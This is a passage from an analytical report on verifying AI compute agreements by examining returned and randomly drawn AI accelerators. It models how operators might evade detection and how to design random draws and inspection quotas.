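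The laboratory could narrow this gap by adding a few steps to its routine. It could photograph every unit on arrival, request attestation and copy the logs before unlocking anything, and include the security components in the X-ray inspection regardless of the reported fault. It would then need to open only suspicious chips and a small sample of the rest. Nobody appears to have tested such a routine on returned accelerators, so its cost and detection rate are unknown.

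### Fault, repair or tampering?

Finding something odd is easier than knowing what caused it. A burn near a power connection may come from a faulty component, a technician's mistake or an attempt to interfere with the chip. Fresh solder may mean that somebody altered the board or that the supplier refurbished it. One card returned to Exxact had a bracket that was bent in shipping, and the card's manufacturer replaced it anyway.

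Firmware evidence can be just as ambiguous. In *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, the owner of a desktop AI computer reports a secure-boot timeout. A reply tells the owner to turn off Secure Boot, a setting that restricts a computer to approved startup software, so that the diagnostic program can run. The setting belongs to the computer, not the GPU, but the advice shows that honest troubleshooting can involve disabling a security feature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts switching off a chip's secure boot as tampering, even where the manufacturer made it optional.

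Protective hardware could also make it harder to tell tampering from an accidental failure. If one of the intrusion-sensing enclosures that O'Gara and colleagues describe deleted a GPU's startup key by mistake, an examiner would find a dead GPU with a missing key, as they would expect after a real break-in.

Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, discusses the same difficulty in a system for monitoring what AI chips compute. A technical mismatch doesn't by itself show whether the cause was cheating, a random bit flip or a software error. Cheaters have less to fear from being caught if they can pass off what inspectors find as malfunctions, but if inspectors treat every malfunction as a violation, false accusations will soon bring down the agreement.

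Even a low rate of false alarms quickly becomes a problem. If inspectors examine 450 failed chips a year, the low estimate for a fleet of 100,000, and 1% of untampered chips look suspicious, they would raise four or five false alarms a year and have about a 1% chance of getting through a year without one. If one returned chip in 1,000 has been tampered with and the examination detects 90% of those, inspectors would find a tampered chip about once every two and a half years, and only about one alarm in 12 would be genuine.

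These rates are invented for illustration, and the real false-alarm rate could easily be higher for chips that have overheated or been through several rounds of troubleshooting. Cankaya recommends testing a verification system beforehand to learn its typical false alarms and their causes. For chip examinations, that would mean practicing on failed chips from customers who have no reason to cheat. If examiners checked about 300 of these chips without a false alarm, they could say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. To show that 450 examinations a year would produce no more than one false alarm a decade, they would need about 13,500 examinations without a false alarm, or 30 years of returns. Because a rate that low would be very hard to demonstrate, inspectors would need a way to handle some false alarms.

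The natural response to a suspicious chip is to investigate further. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists escalating responses to ambiguous findings, from a request for clarification through focused investigation and more intrusive checks to temporary pauses of computing clusters or partial penalties. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on a procedure that reliably ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. That standard is hard to meet for a burned chip, because some damage may destroy the evidence needed to explain it.

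Failure analysis could settle some cases of suspected tampering. If the damage explains the reported fault and the supplier has seen the same pattern in other customers' returns, an innocent explanation is likely. An alteration next to the security module that has nothing to do with the fault deserves more attention, especially if several chips from the same operator have it. Recording authorized repairs in the chip register could help examiners avoid mistaking a refurbisher's work for an operator's.

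Examiners should also be slow to destroy a suspicious chip. Texas Instruments warns that removing layers the wrong way can lose vital information. Once a layer is gone, the operator's own experts also can't check the finding. Both sides would need to agree on the procedure beforehand, or at least have representatives present.

An inspection that finds no tampering has limited value between hostile states. Cankaya would have inspectors check a random sample of any seals but never rely on seals alone, and would treat a processor made by the other side as untrusted even after inspection. This position mainly reflects the fear of backdoors built in at the factory. Returned chips are more useful when a government is checking whether a domestic company has altered a trusted manufacturer's chip, which is an easier problem.

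### The costs that disappear and the costs that remain

A failed chip will be removed anyway, so examining it causes no extra downtime and requires no additional spare. If inspectors examine it at the supplier's laboratory, they also don't need to visit the data center. Avellar and Grunewald consider on-site inspections effective but too labor-intensive and costly for routine use.

Examining failed chips instead of healthy ones saves a large fleet little computing time. Suppose that each of 450 inspections took an eight-GPU server out of service for five hours, roughly the time *SIGMA* reports for returning a node to use when a replacement is available. That would total 18,000 GPU-hours, or about 0.002% of what 100,000 GPUs could provide in a year. Even at the 55 hours *SIGMA* reports before full automation, the loss would be about 0.02%. Removing a server abruptly could waste more computing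 time by interrupting a large training job, but operators could usually schedule inspections to avoid this. Examining failed chips saves more in hardware, because opening a healthy accelerator destroys a device that the operator could have kept using for years.

A destructive examination of a failed accelerator uses up a future spare if the supplier would have refurbished the unit. It may also prevent Nvidia from finding the cause of the fault. Inspectors could avoid much of this loss by doing the non-destructive checks first and opening mainly the units the supplier has decided to scrap. When both parties want to open the same chip, a joint examination would serve them better than two separate ones.

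Inspection also makes the return slower. If examiners held each of 450 chips a year for two weeks, they would have about 17 in storage on average, and a 60-day hold would raise that to about 74. The storage has to be secure, with records of everyone who handled each chip, or an operator could reasonably claim that the damage happened in storage. Somebody has to pay for the examiners and their equipment.

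The delay matters most for warranty credit. Even after sending an advance replacement, the supplier may not close the claim until the failed chip arrives and passes the supplier's checks. An inspection program would need an agreement that handing a chip to the examiners counts as returning it, and that the operator keeps its credit if the examiners damage the chip.

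## Why do the chips an operator declares faulty say little about the rest?

Even a laboratory that caught every altered accelerator and never raised a false alarm would learn only about the chips it received. Those chips differ from the ones still running for two reasons. First, chips that fail tend to be older, hotter or harder-worked than chips that don't, or to come from a worse batch. Second, an operator that has tampered with some of its chips can decline to send them back. An inspector can measure the first bias and partly correct for it. The second is much harder to deal with, because it can leave no tampered chips for the inspector to find, and the operator gives up very little by withholding them.

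### How failed chips differ from working ones

The most detailed public records come from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019. They give the position and failure time of more than 30,000 GPUs, including replacements. Heat affected how long the GPUs lasted. Each cabinet held three cages of GPUs stacked above the cooling unit. *SSH-Net* (2026), which analyzed 19,319 of these GPUs, found that those in the top cage were less likely to survive than those in the bottom cage. This held both for uncorrectable memory errors and for GPUs that lost their connection to the host computer ("fell off the bus").

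Workload probably mattered too. Titan's scheduler usually gave a job a block of GPUs close together in the network, so those GPUs worked hard at the same time even if they sat in different parts of the room. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) allowed for related failures among cabinets close together in the network. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025) added a separate effect for cabinets that stood near each other and shared warm air.

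Chip lifetimes also differ between batches. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses Titan to estimate how fast chips wear out. It reports that Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, but that replacements installed in 2017 lasted significantly longer. Failed GPUs collected in 2018 would probably have included a disproportionate share of the originals.

A few bad servers can cause many of a cluster's failures. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) describes how Meta searched two clusters for "lemon nodes", servers that repeatedly cause jobs to fail. The 24 that Meta found on one cluster made up 1.2% of its servers but were involved in 13% of daily jobs.

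Returns are less likely to reveal tampering in chips that fail less often. Suppose half of a fleet of 100,000 accelerators are old and fail at 0.8% a year, while the other half are new and fail at 0.1%. The operator returns 400 old chips and 50 new ones each year. If someone has altered 1,000 of the new chips, an average of one will fail each year, and the chance that a year's returns include at least one is about 63%. If the altered chips are old, an average of eight will fail each year, and the inspector will almost certainly receive at least one.

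A chip register that records age, batch and rack would reduce this error. The inspector could report on the old and new chips separately and state that the 50 returns give little evidence about the new half.

An operator could also exploit these differences by putting altered chips in the coolest racks and giving them less work. In Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, a self-described Alphabet architect, whose identity the site couldn't verify, says that lower utilization makes a GPU last longer. But an operator that alters chips to get more computation has little reason to leave them half idle. The operator also can't pick 1,000 chips that will never fail. *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of failures in AI clusters, assumes that operators can't identify failure-prone servers in advance. Some altered chips will eventually fail, and the operator will have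 to decide what to do with them.

### A model of withholding

The effect of that decision depends on five quantities:

- f is the share of the fleet that somebody has tampered with.
- h is the failure rate of tampered chips relative to the rest, so h = 2 means that they fail twice as often.
- q is the share of failed tampered chips that the operator hands over.
- m is the number of returned chips that the inspector examines.
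- d is the chance that examining a tampered chip reveals the tampering.

Assume that the operator returns every untampered chip that fails. Tampered chips then enter the return flow in proportion to fhq, and untampered chips in proportion to 1 − f. The tampered share of the returns is

r = fhq / (fhq + 1 − f)

Each examination has a chance dr of finding tampering. If the examinations are independent, the detection probability is

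1 − (1 − dr)ᵐ

The table uses the fleet of 100,000 chips with 450 failures a year and assumes that 1,000 chips, or 1%, have altered security features. That is enough to matter, because on Shavit's figures 1,000 H100s running at full efficiency for a year would supply about 12 times the computation that Google used to train PaLM, its 2022 large language model. The table also assumes that tampered chips fail at the same rate as others and that examinations never miss tampering, so h and d are both 1. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any real fleet.

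| Share of failed tampered chips handed over (q) | Tampered chips expected among 450 returns | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5 | 99% |
| Half | 2.3 | 90% |
| One in 10 | 0.45 | 37% |
| One in 100 | 0.045 | 4% |
| None | 0 | 0% |

Examining more returns helps little if the operator withholds tampered chips. If the operator hands over every failed chip, the inspector needs about 230 returns for a 90% chance of finding a tampered one, which is roughly half a year's supply. If the operator hands over only one in 100 of the tampered chips that fail, the inspector needs about 22,800 returns for the same chance, or 51 years' supply. If the operator hands over none of them, the inspector cannot find one by examining returns.

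Baker gives a similar formula for how many chips inspectors must examine, but uses the tampered share of the whole stock. This works because his inspectors, like Shavit's, choose the chips themselves. An inspector who accepts whatever the operator sends has to use r instead, and the operator can make r as small as it likes.

Weak examinations have almost the same effect as withholding, because the detection formula multiplies d by r. Suppose examiners could find tampering only in chips that still start, and only one chip in three does, as among the GPUs replaced on Delta. Detection would fall from 99% to 78% even if the operator withheld nothing. Inspectors can measure d, for example by slipping deliberately altered chips into the queue and counting how many the examiners find, but they can't measure q this way because withheld chips never reach the examiners.

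An operator that changed only the firmware could withhold fewer chips, because it could restore the approved version on any failed chip that still runs. If its failures followed Delta's proportions, it would need to withhold about three of the 4.5 failed chips.

### What withholding costs the operator

At Delta's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, four or five of 1,000 tampered chips would fail annually. *CEO-DC* (2025), a paper on data-center emissions, lists release prices of $33,000 for one version of the H100 and $44,250 for the newer B200. An operator that returned none of the failed chips would therefore forgo replacements worth about $150,000 to $200,000 a year, on a fleet that cost more than $3 billion at the same prices. The rate calculated from the Llama 3 interruptions is much higher and probably overstates replacements. At that rate, the operator would withhold about 61 chips a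 year, worth $2.0 million to $2.7 million.

The operator would hardly notice the missing hardware. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates cloud providers, reports that experienced providers with clusters of more than 4,000 GPUs keep 2% to 6% of their nodes as spares. In a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, 2% is 2,000. Cui and colleagues project that larger systems could need 5% to 20% extra capacity to cope with GPU failures.

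Some operators don't return any chips. *DumpsterCluster* describes organizations that run second-hand accelerators without vendor support and have to either build up their own repair skills or accept replacing more devices.

An operator may have innocent reasons for keeping a failed chip. The warranty may have expired, or the operator may have paid to keep failed parts for confidentiality. If these reasons apply equally to tampered and untampered chips, they reduce the number of returns but don't change the share of returned chips that were tampered with. However, an operator could also use them selectively to avoid returning tampered chips.

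An inspector can't tell from the number of returns that an operator has withheld a few failed chips. If failures are independent, a yearly total that averages 450 has a standard deviation of about 21, so a shortfall of four or five is too small to distinguish from normal variation. Even an inspector who knew the true failure rate exactly would need about 89 years of returns before the cumulative shortfall reached two standard deviations. For the shortfall to reach that level in a single year, the operator would have to withhold every failure among some 9,400 tampered chips.

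Real totals are even harder to interpret. Delta had six replacements, a count so small that a fleet this size could have anywhere from about 160 to 970 returns a year. Failures on Titan were also correlated, so a hot room or a bad batch could change a total by much more than 21.

Return counts for smaller groups of chips are more revealing. Suppose the operator keeps all 1,000 tampered chips in one hall and returns none of them. A hall of 1,000 untampered chips has about a 1% chance of having no returns in a year, so among 100 such halls, one would probably have none by luck. Over two years the chance falls to about 0.01%, and a hall with no returns would stand out. There might still be an innocent explanation, such as new chips or better cooling, but the inspector would know which hall to examine.

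The operator could avoid this by scattering the tampered chips, but then it may have to withhold more hardware. If technicians swap four-GPU trays and the operator spreads 1,000 tampered chips at random, about 18 of the trays that fail each year will contain at least one tampered chip. If it fills 250 trays with tampered chips, only four or five of those trays will fail a year. Even 18 missing trays would be within the normal variation of the total, but at B200 prices their GPUs alone would be worth about $3 million.

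### When tampered chips come back anyway

These calculations assume that whoever handles returns knows about the tampering. If a supplier altered chips before delivery without the operator's knowledge, the operator would have no reason to hold them back, so q would be close to 1. But returned chips go back to the supplier, so the inspector would have to get to them first.

A cloud tenant might also find a way to run unapproved firmware on rented machines. The tenant couldn't withhold those chips from return, because the cloud company decides which ones go back. But the company may erase the evidence if it reinstalls the firmware between customers.

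A rogue team inside the operator has more control than a tenant but less than the operator's management. Monitoring software may quarantine a failing node automatically, and the repair desk may file a claim before the team can react. To stay hidden for long, the team would have to intercept nearly all of its failed chips. If it intercepted half, examinations would have a 90% chance of exposing the team within a year. If it intercepted nine in 10, the chance would be 37% in the first year and about 74% over three years.

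There is little evidence on which of these is most likely. The closest cases involve smuggling. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) describes a March 2026 US indictment alleging that a technology company's cofounder, then a senior vice president, directed the diversion of $2.5 billion in Nvidia-powered servers to China. These are allegations, and diverting servers is different from altering chips, but they are a reason not to assume that management would be unaware of tampering.

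Smugglers have also allegedly controlled what inspectors saw by showing them replica servers. Avellar and Grunewald similarly worry that remote video inspections are easier to stage than physical visits. Leaving a few dead chips in a storeroom takes almost no effort compared with building replicas or faking video.

Managers who know about the tampering still need help to hide it, because somebody has to tell the repair desk which serial numbers to keep. The instruction can come with a plausible excuse, such as confidential data, but it leaves a record and a possible witness. Baker would supplement inspections with tips and broad authority to interview people, and repair technicians would be good people to interview.

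Tampering may also make chips fail more often. Opening a package could weaken it, and an accelerator with a disabled meter might run harder than the others. Cui and colleagues found that the most vulnerable GPU hardware component on Delta was the GPU System Processor, a recently introduced controller on the chip. Unapproved firmware that interfered with such a controller could plausibly cause faults. Nobody appears to have published failure rates for tampered accelerators, so any value of h is a guess.

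A higher failure rate among tampered chips helps the inspector only if the operator returns some of them. If tampered chips failed three times as often as others, an operator that returned one in 10 of the failed ones would face a 74% chance of detection, up from 37% at the usual failure rate. If they failed 10 times as often, the chance would be back to 99%. But an operator that returned none would still face no chance of detection from returns. At the 10-fold rate, it would have to hide about 45 dead chips a year instead of four or five, and would forgo $1.5 million to $2.0 million in replacements. The higher rate wouldn't change the number of chips it returned, because untampered chips would still fail at the usual rate.

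Finally, selective withholding requires an accurate list of the tampered chips. An operator that altered the chips itself can easily keep a list of 1,000 serial numbers, though the list would be incriminating if anyone found it. The list could also be wrong or lost, especially if the people who altered the chips have left. An operator that knew some of its chips were altered, but not which ones, would have to choose between returning failed chips as usual and returning none. If it returned none, it would lose about 450 replacements a year, worth $15 million to $20 million, and the supplier would notice.

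### What 450 clean examinations can support

Suppose that the inspector examines 450 returned chips, would catch any tampering, and finds none. The inspector can say with 95% confidence that tampered chips make up less than about 0.7% of what enters the return flow. The limit for the whole fleet also depends on h and q. If tampered chips fail at the usual rate and the operator returns all that fail, the fleet limit is also about 0.7%. If the operator returns one in 10 of them, the limit rises to about 6%, and if it returns one in 100, to about 40%. Withholding that many chips would push returns well below normal, which might expose the operator. If the operator returns no tampered chips, the clean result sets no limit on tampering in the fleet.

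Shavit accepts a similar restriction in his scheme, where some chips may have to be exempt from monitoring. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the owner lets the inspector monitor, and Shavit suggests pressing owners to include more chips over time.

Nuclear inspections had a comparable problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency's earlier safeguards focused on facilities that states had declared. Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under those safeguards, so the clean results there were apparently correct. But inspections repeatedly failed to detect secret facilities, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency learned of undeclared facilities mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies.

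Safeguards at declared sites still had some value, since a state that wanted to avoid them had to build elsewhere, at great expense and with some risk that a satellite would spot the construction. Examining declared failures constrains a cheater much less, because an operator can avoid it by not declaring tampered chips faulty and going without a few replacements.

Finding no tampering in returned chips is therefore reasonable evidence against tampering by a supplier, a tenant or a careless team, since none of them controls which chips go back. It is very weak evidence about an operator that plans its cheating, the covert adversary inspectors have most reason to worry about. A confirmed case of tampering shows that somebody altered the chip, regardless of how it was chosen for return, but a single case can't establish how many others there are.

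Chips returned before the program began may be the most useful to an inspector, if the supplier still has them in storage, because the operator chose them before it expected inspectors to look. This would work only once, and chips that the supplier has already scrapped or refurbished would be missing. A cautious operator might also have kept altered chips away from the supplier's own engineers from the start.

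## How can random selection be mixed into the repair flow?

An inspector who wants to learn about a whole fleet has to choose which chips to examine rather than rely on the ones the operator sends. The chosen chips can still be collected and shipped through the normal repair process. In a fleet of 100,000 accelerators with 450 replacements a year, technicians pull about nine failed units a week. They could pull a few working ones on the same rounds, fit spares in their place and ship everything out together. Existing proposals for drawing chips at random are aimed at smuggled chips, but most of the procedure would also work for tampering.

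### How a random return request works

The idea of random return requests appears in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Avellar and Grunewald developed the idea further in 2026. In both versions, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, runs the program.

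1. BIS sets up a chip register, and owners must report any chip that they resell, destroy or lose.
2. BIS or an accredited auditor draws serial numbers at random. CNAS proposes a draw every two weeks.
3. The owner ships each chip within, say, 24 to 48 hours to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office.
4. A chip from the owner's spares, or from a reserve that BIS keeps, fills the slot in the meantime.
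5. Staff compare the chip's identifiers with the records and send it back, ideally within a day or two.

The short deadline makes this a location check. CNAS assumes that smugglers could not get a chip out of China or Russia in time without great difficulty or a good chance of discovery. Avellar and Grunewald also propose that owners use a carrier such as FedEx or DHL, which makes it harder to ship from an unauthorized place. A chip that arrives late or not at all leads to an investigation or an on-site inspection.

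CNAS budgets about $200 per inspection and nearly $11 million a year in fixed costs, mostly for staff at 30 offices. The reserve would hold 100 chips at $40,000 each, enough to replace about half of the chips under inspection in any two-week period if BIS checks 5,000 a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest keeping costs down by starting in a few places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

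Avellar and Grunewald rate the method "high" for effectiveness, the same grade they give on-site inspections. The grade means that state-linked buyers, companies hiding behind shell firms and smuggling brokers would all find the method difficult to evade. Avellar and Grunewald also call it "relatively invasive," one step less intrusive than a visit, and "novel," because nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. These grades are the authors' judgment rather than test results, and they concern where chips are, so they are little guide to how well the same request would detect tampering.

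Both proposals mention tampering. CNAS would give each office a high-resolution camera to look for signs of it and a plug-in scanner to read the chip's ID, and expects the check to take under 10 minutes. The camera might show a broken seal or fresh solder, but it wouldn't show unapproved firmware or a small change under the lid.

A proper tampering check would add a firmware attestation, a copy of the logs and X-ray images, with further tests if anything looked suspicious. Randomly drawn chips suit these checks better than failed ones because nearly all of them still run. But the examiner would have to keep each chip for longer. If an inspector drew 299 chips a year from one operator and kept each for two weeks, about 11 would be away at any time. Keeping each for 60 days would raise that to about 49. The operator would need a spare for each chip that was away.

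The deadline is also less effective against tampering than against smuggling. An operator can't fly a chip out of China in an hour, but it may well be able to reinstall approved firmware in that time. To address this, an inspector could require each chip to attest within minutes of the draw, before anyone removes it. Nuclear inspectors have shortened their notice for similar reasons. Baker notes that countries that accept the International Atomic Energy Agency's stronger rules must admit inspectors to declared sites on two hours' notice, down from 24.

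### How many chips are enough?

When the inspector draws the chips at random, the detection formula for returned chips still works, but with f, the tampered share of the whole fleet, in place of the share among the returns. If d is again the chance that an examination reveals tampering, the number of draws n needed for a detection probability p is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − fd)

This formula adds an allowance for imperfect examinations to the one in CNAS. The table uses a p of 95% and a d of 1, and compares the result with the low and high estimates of ordinary replacements in a fleet of 100,000.

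| Tampered share of the fleet | Chips to draw | Increase on 450 swaps a year | Increase on 6,100 swaps a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 13% | 1% |
| 1% | 299 | 66% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 666% | 49% |

The required sample grows about tenfold each time the tampered share falls tenfold, so finding a small amount of tampering means inspecting many chips. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it. To detect tampering that affects 1% of chips, an inspector would draw about 299 chips whether the fleet had 100,000 or 1 million.

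The inspector also needs more draws if examiners miss some of the tampered chips they see. If they catch 90%, the inspector needs 332 draws instead of 299. If they catch half, as might happen with a camera and a scanner, the inspector needs 598. Improving the examination from 50% to 90% is the cheaper way to reach a 95% chance of detection if it costs less than the 266 extra swaps it avoids.

The draws also need to continue through the year. If the inspector took all 299 chips in January, the operator could start tampering in February with no risk of a random draw until the next January. With 11 or 12 chips drawn every two weeks, an operator that altered 1,000 chips would face a 53% chance of discovery within three months, 78% within six months and 95% within a year. Reaching 95% within any six months would take about 600 draws a year. Inspectors should return each chip to the pool after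 checking it, since an operator could otherwise alter chips that had already passed, knowing they would not be drawn again.

### Do random requests add only a small fraction to existing swaps?

Avellar and Grunewald say so but don't give the number of requests they have in mind. CNAS does, aiming for 90% confidence that smugglers have not taken 10,000 or more chips from a stock of 1 million exported ones. The formula gives 229 inspections. Covering any six-month period doubles that to about 460 a year, or roughly one chip in 2,000. If nine of every 2,000 chips are ordinarily replaced, the extra swap raises replacements by about 11%.

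The original comparison was even more favorable. CNAS estimated that about 5% of AI chips fail each year, or 100 in every 2,000. It based this on Nvidia's reliability specification for the A100, assuming that heavily used chips fail about five times as often because an older GPU did on the Titan supercomputer. Avellar and Grunewald use the replacement rate on Delta, which is less than a tenth of CNAS's estimate.

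The claim therefore holds when the inspector is looking for large-scale smuggling across all exported chips. For one operator, the same rate of requests reveals much less. An operator with 100,000 chips would receive 50 requests a year, and if it had tampered with 1% of its fleet, the inspector would have about a 40% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 95% would take 299 requests a year. If the fleet needed 6,100 replacements a year, those requests would increase swaps by only 5%, but 6,100 is probably much too high. At Delta's rate, the increase would be 66%.

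Still, most of that burden is technicians' time, since a few hundred short swaps a year cost a fleet this size almost no computing.

Random selection is harder to fit into repairs in a small fleet. An operator with 2,000 chips replaces about nine a year. If 1% of the chips (20) have been tampered with, the inspector must draw 277 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. (The formula gives 299, but a small fleet requires fewer because each clean chip drawn noticeably shrinks the remaining pool.) That is about 31 times the usual number of yearly replacements, and if each server holds eight GPUs, technicians would have to open about 70% of the servers.

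Finding 20 chips may not be worth that much trouble. If the inspector worries only about cheating that involves at least 1,000 chips, the operator would have to alter half its fleet, and five draws would have a 97% chance of detecting it. But many small operators might each alter a few chips for a shared purpose. Shavit worries that a government could force several companies to collude, and suggests treating them all as one large owner. Fifty operators with 2,000 chips each would then be subject to 299 draws in total, or about six apiece. That would probably expose tampering with 1% of the combined stock, but if only one of the 50 had altered 20 chips, its six draws would have a 6% chance of detecting it.

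### What Shavit's formula is for

Shavit also calculates a sample size, but he wants to catch forbidden training runs. The chips that count are those that took part in the run, and an examiner can recognize one only if it recorded a fingerprint of the model weights at the time. (He would also accept catching a chip that someone had tampered with to prevent this.)

A run that takes H operations over T days, on chips that each perform a operations a day, needs at least H/(aT) chips. In a fleet of C chips, that is a share of H/(aTC). Each chip records fingerprints at random moments, on average g times a day. (Shavit's own symbol for this rate is f, which would clash with the tampered share.) After a monitoring period of Tₘ days, a chip in the run has at least one fingerprint with probability 1 − e^(−gTₘ). The number of chips to sample in each period is

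s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−gTₘ)))] × (Tₘ/T)

The part in square brackets is the earlier formula, where f is the share of chips in the run and d is the chance of a fingerprint. The last factor spreads the samples over the length of the run.

In Shavit's table, a training run the size of the one that produced PaLM would occupy 82 H100s for a year. He assumes one fingerprint per chip every 10 days, 30-day monitoring periods and a 90% detection probability. The inspector would have to sample 29 chips a year from an operator with 1,000, about 3,000 from one with 100,000 and 299,000 from a world stock of 10 million. The fraction stays at about 3% because the run still uses only 82 chips, so a larger stock makes each sampled chip less likely to be one of them.

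Larger runs are much easier to catch. A projected run 50 times the size would keep about 4,000 H100s busy for a year, and 60 samples from a fleet of 100,000 would be enough to detect it. Shavit's numbers apply to training runs, not to tampering in general. His calculation would not cover an operator that altered 20 chips to hide their location while no training run was in progress. An inspector can still use his method, which is to decide how much hidden computing matters and convert that into a number of chips.

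Shavit finds that an operator gains little by using fewer chips for longer so that each draw is less likely to pick one of them. A longer run passes through more rounds of sampling, and even extending it to 100 times its original length reduces the detection probability by less than 5%. Much the same should apply to physical tampering, since an altered chip stays altered and every round is another chance to draw it.

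### Where in the flow should the draw happen?

The published proposals don't compare ways of combining random draws with repairs, so the designs below come from the same arithmetic. They all use the fleet of 100,000 chips, with 450 failures a year and 1,000 tampered chips that fail at the ordinary rate, and assume that examinations never miss tampering.

| Design | Chips examined in a normal year | Operator returns every failed chip | Operator withholds failed chips that it tampered with | Operator also declares only 45 faults a year |
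|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random half of declared failures | 225 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| One extra random chip for each declared failure | 450 | 99% | 99% | 36% |
| Fixed quota of random chips | 299 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Fixed quota plus a random fifth of declared failures | 389 | 98% | 95% | 95% |

Examiners can save laboratory time by inspecting only a random sample of the declared failures in depth, and the operator can't predict which chips they will open. But the operator has already decided which chips to return, so sampling randomly from those doesn't remove the selection bias.

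Taking an extra chip at each repair is more promising. The technicians, spares and shipping crates are already there, and the inspector rather than the operator picks the extra chip. But the operator still controls the number of draws. If it declares 45 faults instead of 450, the inspector gets 45 random chips and the detection probability falls from 99% to 36%.

An operator that hid 405 failures would forgo replacements worth $13 million to $18 million a year, roughly 90 times the cost of hiding only the failures of tampered chips. But $18 million is less than 1% of the price of the fleet, and an operator without a warranty would lose nothing by declaring fewer faults. If an operator underreported from the first day, the inspector would have no earlier total to compare with.

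A badly written rule could be easy to avoid. If the inspector takes one extra chip per repair visit, rather than per failed chip, the operator can store its failed chips and schedule one visit a month, which leaves 12 draws a year and an 11% chance of detection. Fewer than 40 failed chips would be waiting at a time, and a fleet this size could easily replace them from its spares.

Under a fixed quota, the inspector randomly draws 299 chips a year, however many faults the operator declares, and uses the repair routine only to move them. A weekly shipment of nine failed chips might also carry about six randomly drawn ones. If no repair is due, technicians have to pull the drawn chips anyway. The inspector also shouldn't let a draw wait for the next convenient visit, because an operator that could postpone the visit would gain time to prepare.

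Even with a quota in place, it is useful to examine some declared failures as well, mainly because chips that the supplier was about to scrap cost almost nothing to open. With random chips, an inspector would have to open 299, destroying $10 million to $13 million of working hardware, to have a 95% chance of finding a kind of tampering that shows only inside the package. Opening 30 would give a 26% chance. Declared failures are a biased sample, but they can still reveal tampering by a supplier or a cloud tenant.

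Comparing the randomly selected chips with the declared failures could also help show who did the tampering. Suppose examiners found three tampered chips among 299 random ones, about 1%, and none among 450 declared failures. At a 1% rate, they would expect four or five in the second group, and the chance of finding none would be only about 1%. The result would suggest, but not prove, that someone knew which chips to keep back, because three finds are also consistent with a true rate as low as 0.2%, at which finding none among the declared failures would be unsurprising.

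The inspector could also sample more heavily from failed chips that the operator has kept. If the register listed 50 of these and four had been tampered with, examining 25 at random would find at least one of the four about 94% of the time. An operator might respond by listing its dead chips as working, but they would fail to attest when asked, so regular attestations would soon reveal them.

Every chip eventually leaves service, and inspectors could examine some of them cheaply at that point. Baker proposes that inspectors attend the destruction of AI chips to make sure that nobody diverts them. The same inspectors could first open a random sample of the chips. The operator would have to account for every chip in the register, so it couldn't secretly hold back the tampered ones. However, inspectors might not find the evidence until years after the cheating.

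CNAS would inspect high-risk buyers more often than trusted cloud companies, and might exempt purchases of eight chips or fewer. Uneven rates can save effort, but they are risky within a single operator's fleet, because the operator can put its tampered chips where inspectors rarely look. If 80% of 299 draws went to the older half of a fleet and the operator altered 1,000 chips in the newer half, the chance of detecting the tampering would drop from 95% to 70%. Every group of chips should therefore get a reasonable share of the draws, even if it looks harmless.

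### A draw that neither side can rig

An inspector who chooses serial numbers in private could claim that a targeted search was random, perhaps to get a particular company's hardware. An operator that ran the draw could avoid selecting its tampered chips. Even an honest draw is of limited use if the other side doesn't trust it.

*Unpredictable Sampling*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example from trade of selection that was not random. A port authority tests one crate of imported fruit, finds a pest and blocks the cargo, which rots. Later tests find no other infected fruit, and the authority admits that an anonymous caller had told it which crate to open. NIST proposes a public source of time-stamped random numbers whose origin can be confirmed, so that everyone can tell a random test from a targeted one. The distinction matters for fairness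 and also for statistics, because a tampered chip found through a tip provides almost no evidence of how common tampering is.

For accelerators, a draw could work as follows. NIST supplies the idea of public randomness, and the other steps are standard cryptography.

1. The two sides agree on a future time, a public source of random numbers and the number of chips to draw.
2. Before that time, the operator fixes its inventory and publishes a hash of the list, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single entry. The list itself can stay confidential.
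3. At the agreed time, the source publishes its random value.
4. A program combines that value with each serial number, hashes the result and sorts the chips by it. The first 299 in the sorted list are the sample.
5. The operator shows the list to the inspector, who checks it against the published hash and repeats the calculation.

To prevent either side from steering the selection, the operator must commit to its inventory list before the random value is generated, and the value must come from a source neither side controls. An operator that knew the value in advance could work out which chips would be selected and remove them from the inventory. An inspector that supplied the value after seeing the list could try thousands of numbers until one picked the chips it wanted.

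NIST and BIS both belong to the Department of Commerce, so a foreign operator might not trust NIST's public value, fearing that inspectors could learn it early. To address this, each side could also choose a secret random number, publish a hash of it beforehand, and reveal the number afterward. The program would then combine the two numbers with the public value. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one of the three is. Either side could still refuse to reveal its number if it disliked the likely outcome, so the rules would have to count a refusal as a failed inspection.

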